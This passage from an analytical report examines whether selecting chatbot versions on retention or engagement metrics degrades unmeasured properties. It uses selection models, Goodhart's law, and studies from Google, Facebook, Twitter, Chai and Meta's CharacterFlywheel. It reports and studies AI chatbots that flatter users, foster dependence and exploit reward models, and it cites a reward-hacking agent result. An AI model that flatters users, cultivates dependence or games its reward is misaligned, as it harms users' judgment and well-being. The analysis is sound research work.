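Retention doesn't quite fit the theorem. The score in the theorem's model ignores the uncounted features entirely, but people probably decide whether to come back based on many things that no designer listed, including whether the chatbot helped. Retention is therefore more like a score that counts most of the right things with the wrong weights, and it is less clear whether such a score is dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that some scores that match human values very closely would still be catastrophic to optimize. However, the proof constructs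 an artificial score, and the paper concludes that most natural scores will probably be well aligned if they are required to match closely.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is less reassuring, and its example is closer to retention. An agent can pass through an intermediate state on the way to a valuable goal, but after reaching the goal it must wait a very long time before it can try again. If the intermediate state earns even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent scores highest by staying there. For a company that wants to help people, a user's return is also an intermediate step. A tutor rewarded a little for each visit might score highest by never finishing the lesson. This is a worst case, since the agent optimizes perfectly.

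### Twenty launches with a small correlation

A simpler model shows how a gate could damage a property that nobody measures without any single launch looking alarming. Each candidate change has an effect $M$ on the metric and an effect $U$ on an unmeasured property, such as how honest the chatbot is about its mistakes. Both effects average zero across candidates, and the unit for each is its standard deviation across candidates. They follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If the company ships only the changes with $M$ above a threshold $c$, the average effect of a launch on the property is

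$$E[U\mid M>c]=\rho\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $c$. For a threshold of one standard deviation, about 16% of candidates ship and the fraction equals 1.525. With a correlation of −0.3, the property falls by 0.46 standard deviations per launch on average, or by about 9 after 20 launches.

| Correlation | Expected change in the property after 20 launches | Typical variation around it |
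|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −9.2 | 4.3 |
| −0.1 | −3.1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| +0.3 | +9.2 | 4.3 |

If the property is uncorrelated with the metric, it has no expected drift, but each launch still changes it at random, and after 20 launches it has typically moved by about 4.5 standard deviations. A company's model could therefore become a good deal less honest through bad luck, without any selection against honesty.

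Even at −0.3, nearly a third of the launches improve the property, so someone who examined them one by one might reasonably conclude that there was no pattern. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of launches, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the drift exceeds the random variation after about five launches. At −0.1, this takes about 43 launches.

In this model, the company loses 0.3 standard deviations of the property for each standard deviation it gains on the metric, whatever the threshold. A higher threshold does less total damage only because fewer changes pass, so the metric improves less too.

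These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure several quantities before applying the model to itself, including how large a standard deviation is in practice. If a typical change moves honesty by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, a fall of nine standard deviations is less than a tenth of a point, which is too small to worry about. The same fall would be a serious loss if a typical change moved honesty by a full point.

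The company would also need to know the average effect of its candidates before selection. Engineers trying to make the chatbot more honest might propose changes that improve honesty by 0.5 standard deviations on average, enough to offset the gate. The company would also have to check whether the effects of successive launches add up and how noisy its tests are. If half the variation in test results were sampling error and the threshold were one standard deviation of those results, the loss after 20 launches would be about 6.5 instead of 9.

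### Measuring the correlation

The correlation is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it has to hold across changes rather than across users. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a study from Netflix, explains the difference with clicks and purchases. Users who click more may also buy more, but a change that makes headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. A company that looked only at the correlation across users would conclude that clicks were a good metric to select on.

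Comparing the results of past experiments may not show whether selecting on a metric helps. If the treatment group happens to contain a larger share of keen users, both clicks and purchases will look higher, so the sampling errors are correlated. Suppose the true effects of changes on the two measures have variance 1 each and covariance −0.3, while the sampling errors have variance 1 each and covariance +0.5. The estimated effects then have variance 2 and covariance 0.2, which gives a correlation of +0.1. The company would believe that its metric was mildly helpful when selecting on it was doing harm.

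Bibaut and colleagues correct for this by estimating the covariance of the sampling errors from the whole user base and subtracting it. In 96 comparisons at Netflix, the method typically removed about 63% of the bias. Even with a million users per experiment, the apparent relationship between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Sigerson and colleagues describe another method, which splits each experiment's users at random and compares the effect on one measure in the first half with the effect on the other measure in the second half, so that the errors are independent.

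Both methods need data on the property, so neither can be used on one that hasn't been measured. Someone would first have to measure it in a sample of past experiments, much as Bing's panel labeled old experiments as good or bad for users. Measuring slow effects requires experiments that ran for a long time, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large and representative collection of them.

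### The same gate with a positive correlation

The experimenters' best reply is in the table's last row. If the correlation is +0.3, the gate improves the unmeasured property by about 9 standard deviations in 20 launches. A company that picked changes at random would not get this benefit. Many improvements plausibly work this way, since a chatbot that answers faster, makes fewer errors and understands questions better will bring people back and also serve them well in ways the company doesn't record. The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that a change's short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign.

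Selection amplifies whatever relationship exists between the metric and an unmeasured property, and that relationship is an empirical matter, so the mathematics doesn't favor the critics. This reply isn't decisive, because a chatbot has many unmeasured properties and their correlations with the metric can change. One gate can make the chatbot clearer but also more flattering. A correlation may also fall over time. Early changes can fix obvious flaws, which helps everyone. Once those are fixed, a larger share of the remaining ways to raise retention may involve a trade-off, as in the recommender example after its best point.

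The normal distribution is a favorable assumption because, when the correlation is positive, it implies that a larger gain on the metric always predicts a larger gain in the property, however extreme the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is very large. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the metric further can become useless for the goal or even harmful to it.

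The broken version of Bing is an example of such a gap, because it raised revenue far more than most genuine improvements could. A company therefore has reason to be most suspicious of its biggest wins. Bing's alarm for sudden jumps in revenue already prompts some of this scrutiny, but engineers designed it to catch errors such as double billing, and a real gain that came from harming users would pass that check.

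## Do short-run business metrics track what is good for users?

A promotion gate helps or harms users depending on whether the changes that raise its metric are also good for them. Experimenters expect that they mostly are, because people abandon products that disappoint them. *A Dirty Dozen* describes the metrics in an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) as measurable in a short experiment but indicative of long-term business value and user satisfaction. Critics expect some changes to raise the metric while harming users, wherever people don't notice the harm or find it hard to stop using the product.

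Both sides know that a metric can mislead for a few weeks, as queries and revenue did during the Bing bug. They disagree about what happens later. The experimenters think business results should match users' interests again if a company runs longer tests or picks a metric that predicts the long run. The critics think some changes will bring people back for months without making them better off, and that a longer test will only make the company more confident in those changes.

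### Google's users learn to ignore ads

Putting more ads on a search page raises revenue at first. Google's ads team suspected that it also teaches people to ignore ads, which would shrink or erase the gain over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a longer test alone can't measure this. Suppose the group with extra ads brings in 4% more revenue than the control group in March and 2% more in May. Its users may have started to ignore ads, but the season or another change to the ads system could also explain the drop. These influences can be larger than the learning effect, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for them statistically.

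They solved the problem by showing both groups the same ads for a period after the test. If the group that used to get extra ads still clicks less during that period, the cause must be the ads it saw earlier.

This method gives no result until the test ends, which can take months. To track the learning as it happens, the team also picks a new random set of browsers each day and shows them the extra ads for that day only. These browsers get the same treatment as the group that has had extra ads all along, but without its history, so the difference in clicking between the two on any day measures what the long-treated group has learned so far.

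For ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. If $L$ is the eventual change, the change after $t$ days is roughly

$$L\,(1-e^{-kt}),$$

with about the same learning rate $k$ for all ten. As an invented example, suppose extra ads raise revenue by 4% before anybody adapts, users eventually become 6% less willing to click, and half of that change takes 60 days:

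| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +4.0% |
| 14 days | 0.9% | +3.1% |
| 90 days | 3.9% | about 0 |
| Eventually | 6.0% | −2.2% |

A company that decided after two weeks would promote a change that loses money.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people came to click more or less depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good the page behind it was. Because each study took about three months, the team built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available in a short test, and used it to create a new criterion for evaluating experiments. In 2011 Google also changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. On phones, where the learning effects were strong, Google cut the number of ads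 by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

The team had few studies to build the model from, and found changes to the page's design much harder to model. But the basic finding also holds outside Google. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied the number of ads on the radio service Pandora for 21 months, and found listeners about three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) also describes experiments designed to track how members' behavior changes with the ads they see.

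Google's experience supports the experimenters, since measuring its own long-run revenue better led the company to show fewer and better ads. However, the only evidence about users' interests was how readily they clicked. This was a reasonable guide because people who click on a bad ad usually find out within seconds and can be warier next time, whereas people who take bad advice from a chatbot may never find out.

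### Facebook counts comments

Facebook tried to fix its metric by changing what it counted. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family, even though he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked company documents, describe Facebook's points system. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A substantial comment or message was worth 30, so a post with 10 substantial comments scored more than one with 200 likes, before Facebook adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved.

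The formula did not distinguish friendly conversations from arguments. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were adapting to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change.

Staff then proposed fixes, including one to stop boosting posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on posts about health and civic matters, this change reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal account of the meeting, wouldn't launch the change if it materially lowered MSI. Under this rule, Facebook could reject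 a fix because it removed interactions that the researchers considered harmful. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

The leaked documents are good evidence about how the company made decisions, but weaker evidence about users, because the findings mostly concern what people posted and shared rather than how their lives went. A Facebook executive also fairly pointed out that people will find ways to exploit any ranking formula. Still, Facebook had chosen meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a metric partly because it thought interacting with friends was better for people than passive scrolling. Once MSI became the company's measure of success, evidence that some interactions were bad for people wasn't enough to override it.

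### What people answer and what they want to see

A more direct check is to ask people whether they want what an engagement-based ranking shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

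Twitter users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), and its political posts expressed more hostility toward the other side (0.24). The algorithm's posts also made readers feel all four emotions in the survey more strongly, including happiness. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. An A/B test on time spent would therefore favor the algorithm even for political posts, where users preferred the chronological feed.

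Stated preferences aren't the same as welfare either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's posts by what that person had asked for, the posts were less angry and less partisan, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

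*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what people say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) completed a survey of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model identified which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm chose to promote from among them.

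The gap was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the results don't show that the algorithm goes against everybody's values.

How well engagement reflects users' values seems to depend heavily on the kind of engagement. Participants' likes and reposts correlated with their values at about 0.2 to 0.4, while replies hardly correlated with them, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to posts because they object to them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like. Both companies presumably reasoned that people who take the trouble to write care more, which is true but doesn't mean they want more of the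 same. The individual engagement data came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The same chatbot behavior that appeals to people can also mislead them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A randomly chosen half got a version that took their side. Afterwards, all participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

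People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to the other version. They also rated its answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

Nobody independently judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people who became more confident may have had good reason to. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people in all, dealt with this by asking each person to imagine having written a Reddit post about a dispute in which the site's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic answer considered themselves 43 to 62% more in the right and were 21 to 28% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those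 who read a critical answer.

The experiments show that people can prefer an answer that makes their judgment and intentions worse, at least by the standard of Reddit's readers. Cheng and colleagues recorded what participants said they would do but didn't observe later visits, so the experiments don't establish whether people return for such answers.

The comparison was also unusual. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Unsurprisingly, people would rather return to the first. A company would more often choose between a flattering model and a balanced one that sympathizes with the user and also explains the other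 person's view. People might rather return to the balanced model than to either chatbot in the study. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

So it remains uncertain how large an advantage flattery would have in an A/B test, but a promotion gate can select for flattery even if the advantage is small. The sycophantic version was also realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, raised the same worry about a model in public use.

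### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people grow tired of such a chatbot or come to depend on it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, and to either emotional topics or British politics.

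The table compares relationship-seeking settings with relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on 100-point scales, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
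| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The first two rows support the experimenters' advice to test for longer. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions lost almost two thirds of their advantage in engagement, partly because people tired of them and partly because they came to like the colder versions more. A team that decided on the first day would have badly overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking versions.

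The rows on sadness and future companionship are harder for the experimenters to explain. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet they became sadder at the end of conversations and wanted more AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, which separates liking from wanting. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A company that counts returning users would record such a person as a success.

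There is little support here for the stronger claim that friendly chatbots make people worse off. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any harm or benefit in a general population over one month was probably small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But a non-randomized comparison with a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once suggested that the political conversations had helped and the emotional ones had made no difference.

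The study also didn't measure how much people would have chosen to use each version, because the schedule set the number of conversations. The effects were largest at a moderate setting. The most relationship-seeking version put some people off, so a company that selected on engagement would probably stop well short of it. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already not far below the most appealing setting.

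A longer study outside the laboratory points the same way but is weaker evidence. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on this study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and this seemed to make them lonelier. The study didn't assign chatbot use at random, so something else in people's lives may have caused both. If the finding is right, though, some users return because the chatbot didn't relieve their loneliness last time.

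### When quality keeps people

Much of the evidence so far concerns single features that researchers chose because they suspected a conflict. Companies see many more changes, and people who have worked on those changes report that quality and retention often go together. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) summarizes a day of discussion among 18 experts from seven large platforms and several research institutions. The organizers drafted 20 propositions about how to rank posts and videos before the workshop, and the group debated and revised them.

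The group agreed that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. But platforms can raise it further by adding other information, such as measures of an item's quality or survey answers about, for example, how interested a user is in a particular post. Many platforms already train models to predict these survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The answers also tend to agree with the platforms' measures of harmful content. A company that ranks only by clicks and comments may therefore be giving users a worse product and losing some of them.

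This is a problem for anyone who thinks that business success and users' interests are generally opposed. It fits the Google study and has some independent support. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much they liked and shared posts. Companies could have made such changes without losing much engagement.

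The evidence is also limited because it is partly the shared judgment of people who build ranking systems, and much of the underlying data is private. A survey about one post can't show whether an hour of such posts was time well spent. Cunningham and colleagues found that typical experiments seldom detect effects of ranking changes on broader measures, such as satisfaction or well-being. A platform that finds no effect on well-being usually can't tell whether the change hardly matters to people's lives or the experiment was too small and too short to detect how it matters.

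### Forecasting the long run

If retention over a year is a better guide than clicks over a week, companies need a way to estimate it without waiting a year. *Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics* (2022) describes this problem at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Some effects take six months or more to appear, and tests that long slow the company down. Lyft instead forecasts each user's future retention and revenue and compares the forecasts for the experiment's two groups.

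In general, an analyst first uses past data to estimate $f(S)$, the average long-term outcome for users whose short-term behavior is $S$. The predicted effect of a new version is then

$$\overline{f(S)}_{\text{new}}-\overline{f(S)}_{\text{old}},$$

the difference between the two groups' average forecasts.

Suppose that 60% of riders who took at least three trips in their first month were still customers a year later, compared with 20% of the rest. A new version raises the share who take three trips from 50% to 55%, so the forecast for retention after a year rises from 40% to 42%. That forecast is correct only if the extra riders behave like the others who took three trips. If they took the third trip because the new version offered a one-time discount, they may still have a 20% chance of staying, in which case retention won't rise.

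The forecast therefore assumes that the new version affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term behavior in the model, and that the old relationship between the two still holds. A company can check these assumptions against past experiments if enough of them ran for a long time. Google's ads model is a relatively favorable case because the team had measured user learning directly and knew that ad quality was driving it.

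Even a perfect forecast of retention only replaces one business metric with another, though often a better one. It would expose many tricks that annoy people, since annoyed people eventually leave, and it would detect the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found. But it would miss harms that users don't notice, and it could reward harms that make users dependent and so keep them from leaving. Lengthening the test from a week to a year doesn't change this, because dependent users would still be using the product after a year.

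How well retention tracks what is good for users depends on the product. It is probably a good guide for a search engine, because someone looking for a phone number can tell whether the search worked and can easily switch to a rival. It is a poorer guide for a product that gives personal advice or companionship, where people can't easily judge the result and may come back because their need wasn't met.

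However, the long-term outcome in the forecasting method doesn't have to be retention. An analyst could use well-being after a year instead and learn which short-term behavior predicts it. But hardly any company has recorded the well-being of the people in its experiments.

### Measuring profit and welfare in the same people

To settle the question, a company would have to randomize users between two versions and record both its business metrics and some measure of welfare that it doesn't profit from. Facebook has come close. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that Facebook keeps a random group of users out of its experiments to measure the experiments' combined effect. Since 2013, 0.5% of users have seen no ads. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 people from this group and from users who saw ads, and used choices with real stakes to find out how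 much they valued access to Facebook. The two groups' valuations didn't differ significantly.

This is reassuring about ads, and it shows that a company can combine a very long randomized test with a question about how much people value the product. But the survey reached only people who were still using Facebook. The amount someone would want to be paid to give up a product is also an imperfect measure of welfare, because a person who feels unable to stop might ask for a great deal.

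For a chatbot, a better test would keep people on the same version for at least several months and survey a random sample of each group before and after. Besides standard questions about mood and loneliness, the survey could ask whether users had made up with a friend or regretted acting on the chatbot's advice, since a chatbot that flatters users or discourages them from leaving might do harm in these areas. The test should also follow people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may have left because it helped them or because it didn't.

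The numbers are manageable for a large company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual threshold, it needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 6{,}300$$

completed surveys in each group. If answers from before the test explain half the variation in later ones, about 3,100 are enough. For a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, the first figure rises to about 39,000. The harder problem is getting people to answer. If 2% of users respond, the company has to invite almost two million in each group to get 39,000 surveys, and those who respond may be unusually fond of the chatbot.

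One such test would show whether one change helped both the company and its users. To learn whether changes that raise retention generally raise welfare too, the company would have to repeat the test for many changes. With 50 changes and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.53, and errors in measuring each effect would add to the uncertainty. A company that can't run 50 long tests could start with the changes that raised retention most, along with a few chosen at random for comparison. If the changes that raised retention most didn't improve users' welfare, the company would have good reason to stop promoting models on retention alone.

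## How strong is the pressure from repeated selection?

A flawed business metric does little harm if promotion decisions hardly shape the models. One objection to the critics is that these decisions carry too little information to shape them much. A gate that only accepts or rejects gives at most one bit about each proposed change, while a language model has billions of parameters.

### Counting the bits

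A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is more likely, the answer gives less information on average. A gate that accepts one proposal in ten gives only about 0.47 bits per proposal, because most proposals are rejected, as expected. Choosing the best of eight candidates takes three bits, since three yes-or-no answers can single out one of 2³ = 8.

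A company that made a decision every five hours would make at most 1,752 decisions a year (8,760 hours / 5). At one bit per decision, those could specify about 110 of the 70 billion parameters in a mid-sized language model, assuming 16 bits per parameter.

A bit can at most double how common a property is. If 1% of candidates flatter users heavily and the company keeps the better-scoring half, at most 2% of those it keeps will be heavy flatterers. If it picks the best of eight, the chance that it picks one is at most 8%. The typical effect is smaller. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a bound on how far picking the best of $n$ random samples shifts the overall distribution:

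$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of eight random candidates applies about 1.7 bits (1.2 nats) of selection pressure. A random pick from the top eighth of everything the engineers might have produced would apply three bits, but the best of eight often falls outside that top eighth.

Small shifts can still add up. Suppose a company builds eight random variants of its model every month and promotes the one with the best retention. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. After a year, the model would be about 17 standard deviations ahead of where it started, and the company would have used only 36 bits, three a month. If half the variance in test results were noise, the model would still be about 12 ahead. This assumes that each month's variants differ as much as the last month's, which is harder to achieve once the easy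 improvements are gone. The example shows that a shortage of bits limits how many separate properties a company can control more than how far it can push one of them.

### A few bits in the right place

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how much a few bits can improve a model in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to set 13 new numbers, totaling 208 bits, in a language model with about seven billion parameters. The model's score on grade-school math problems rose from 76% to 91%, though one of the paper's tables gives a starting score of 88%, so the gain may be smaller. A gate that decides every five hours could supply eight times as many bits in a year.

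Finding the right 208 bits took far more than 208 bits of information, though. The training program sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes, so it used up to 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. A gate that makes one decision every five hours would take 51 years to make that many.

Such small changes probably work because the model already has most of the ability it needs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing less than 0.5% of a model's parameters matched the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that a few well-aimed bits can greatly improve a strong model at a task it can nearly do, but can't teach it something like language from scratch. By this reasoning, a gate could make a chatbot more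 flattering with few decisions, since a model trained on human writing can already flatter.

The bigger problem with counting bits is that the candidates usually aren't random. When a legislature votes on a 500-page bill, the vote supplies one bit, but how much the law changes depends on the bill's drafters. Similarly, if engineers have trained a candidate on millions of user reactions to keep people chatting, one favorable A/B test result puts all that training into effect.

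Engineers also see how large the measured gain was, not just whether the candidate passed, which helps them decide what to try next. If true effects and sampling errors are both normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the true effects is four times that of the errors, the measured gain provides ½ log₂(1 + 4²), or about two, bits of information about the true effect.

### Chai picks among four replies

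*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of selection for engagement at Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Choosing one reply from four supplies at most two bits of selection, but the app did this for every message. In A/B tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer.

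A 30-day test on new users compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. This supports Irvine and colleagues' view that a company shouldn't settle for the metric that is easiest to raise. But they treated retention itself as the goal and didn't ask whether the people who stayed were better off.

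### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* follows the chatbot behind Meta's AI characters through a much longer series of promotions. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions based on Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They released the last eight to the public, about one a month.

Each round starts with recent conversations, which the team filters for privacy and safety, limiting any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, and the team trains a reward model on their choices. Several existing models then write replies to the sampled messages, and the team trains the new chatbot to imitate the replies that score highest. After further fixes for safety and style, the team trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning with the reward model. The team then picks a candidate with offline tests and runs a seven-day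 A/B test. Once the new version is in use, the next round starts with its conversations.

Training on conversations from the latest version adds to the pressure. In an A/B test, a model the team trained on these conversations had 10.6% greater engagement depth than one trained on older conversations.

Nie and colleagues define breadth and depth as follows. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engages in period $d$ of the test and 0 if not, and let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement, such as the number of messages sent. With $n$ users and $D$ periods,

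$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{nD}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d},\qquad\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with }S_i>0}.$$

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who don't engage at all. Suppose 40 users send 2,000 messages in total, an average of 50. If a new version drives away ten light users who sent five each, the other 30 still send 1,950, and the average rises 30% to 65 although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so it helps to look at both.

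The table shows results for the eight public versions. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, on messages from users and internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' messages | Win rate, testers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
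| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions raised both measures, and both gains were statistically significant for four of them (10, 11, 13 and 14). Nie and colleagues say seven versions raised both, but version 8 slightly lowered breadth.

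If the gains multiply from one version to the next, the series raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The long-run gain may be smaller, because seven days is too short to see whether a new version's appeal fades. Some of the gain came from new features. For example, pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, nearly all of that version's gain.

People engaged with the chatbot far more, even though eight yes-or-no decisions supply at most eight bits of information, which would suggest almost no pressure. Most of the pressure must have come from training, since nearly every candidate that reached the A/B tests was already an improvement. The tests also influenced training. When one reinforcement learning method beat another by 1.5% on breadth, the team switched to it for later versions.

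### The version that went too far

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' messages, but depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those the reward model was trained to score. This is extremal Goodhart. The reward model was also weak to begin with. The one trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators 62% of the time on the next batch of prepared conversations and only 55% when annotators chatted with the model themselves, compared with 50% for guessing.

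*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result for a recommender system. One training method improved some reward scores without significantly changing live engagement. Another method, which limited training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, raised engagement, but it was tested separately and at a different time.

After version 12, Meta's team decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for this ceiling is thin. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it, yet version 11 did well and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, since no other version had a gap above 11 points. Because there was only one clear failure, it's hard to know whether a high win rate or a large gap is the better warning sign.

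The live test revealed this failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward model's score. It had no separate measure for checking engagement itself.

### What else changed in the chatbot

Nie and colleagues also tracked refusals and tone. The share of users' messages that the chatbot refused without good reason fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the paper's appendix. The main text reports lower rates but also a large fall. The chatbot preached less, and the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole series.

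Users probably welcomed most of these changes. However, a more positive chatbot may also agree too readily, and the paper has no measure of sycophancy that would show whether this happened. The team knew about the risk and didn't use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because it had found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

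Some properties changed without anyone selecting for them. Between versions 8 and 14, the score on one programming benchmark fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while the score on another stayed at 76.2%. Few people ask these characters for code, so the loss may not matter much, but it shows that a property can get worse during a run of mostly successful promotions.

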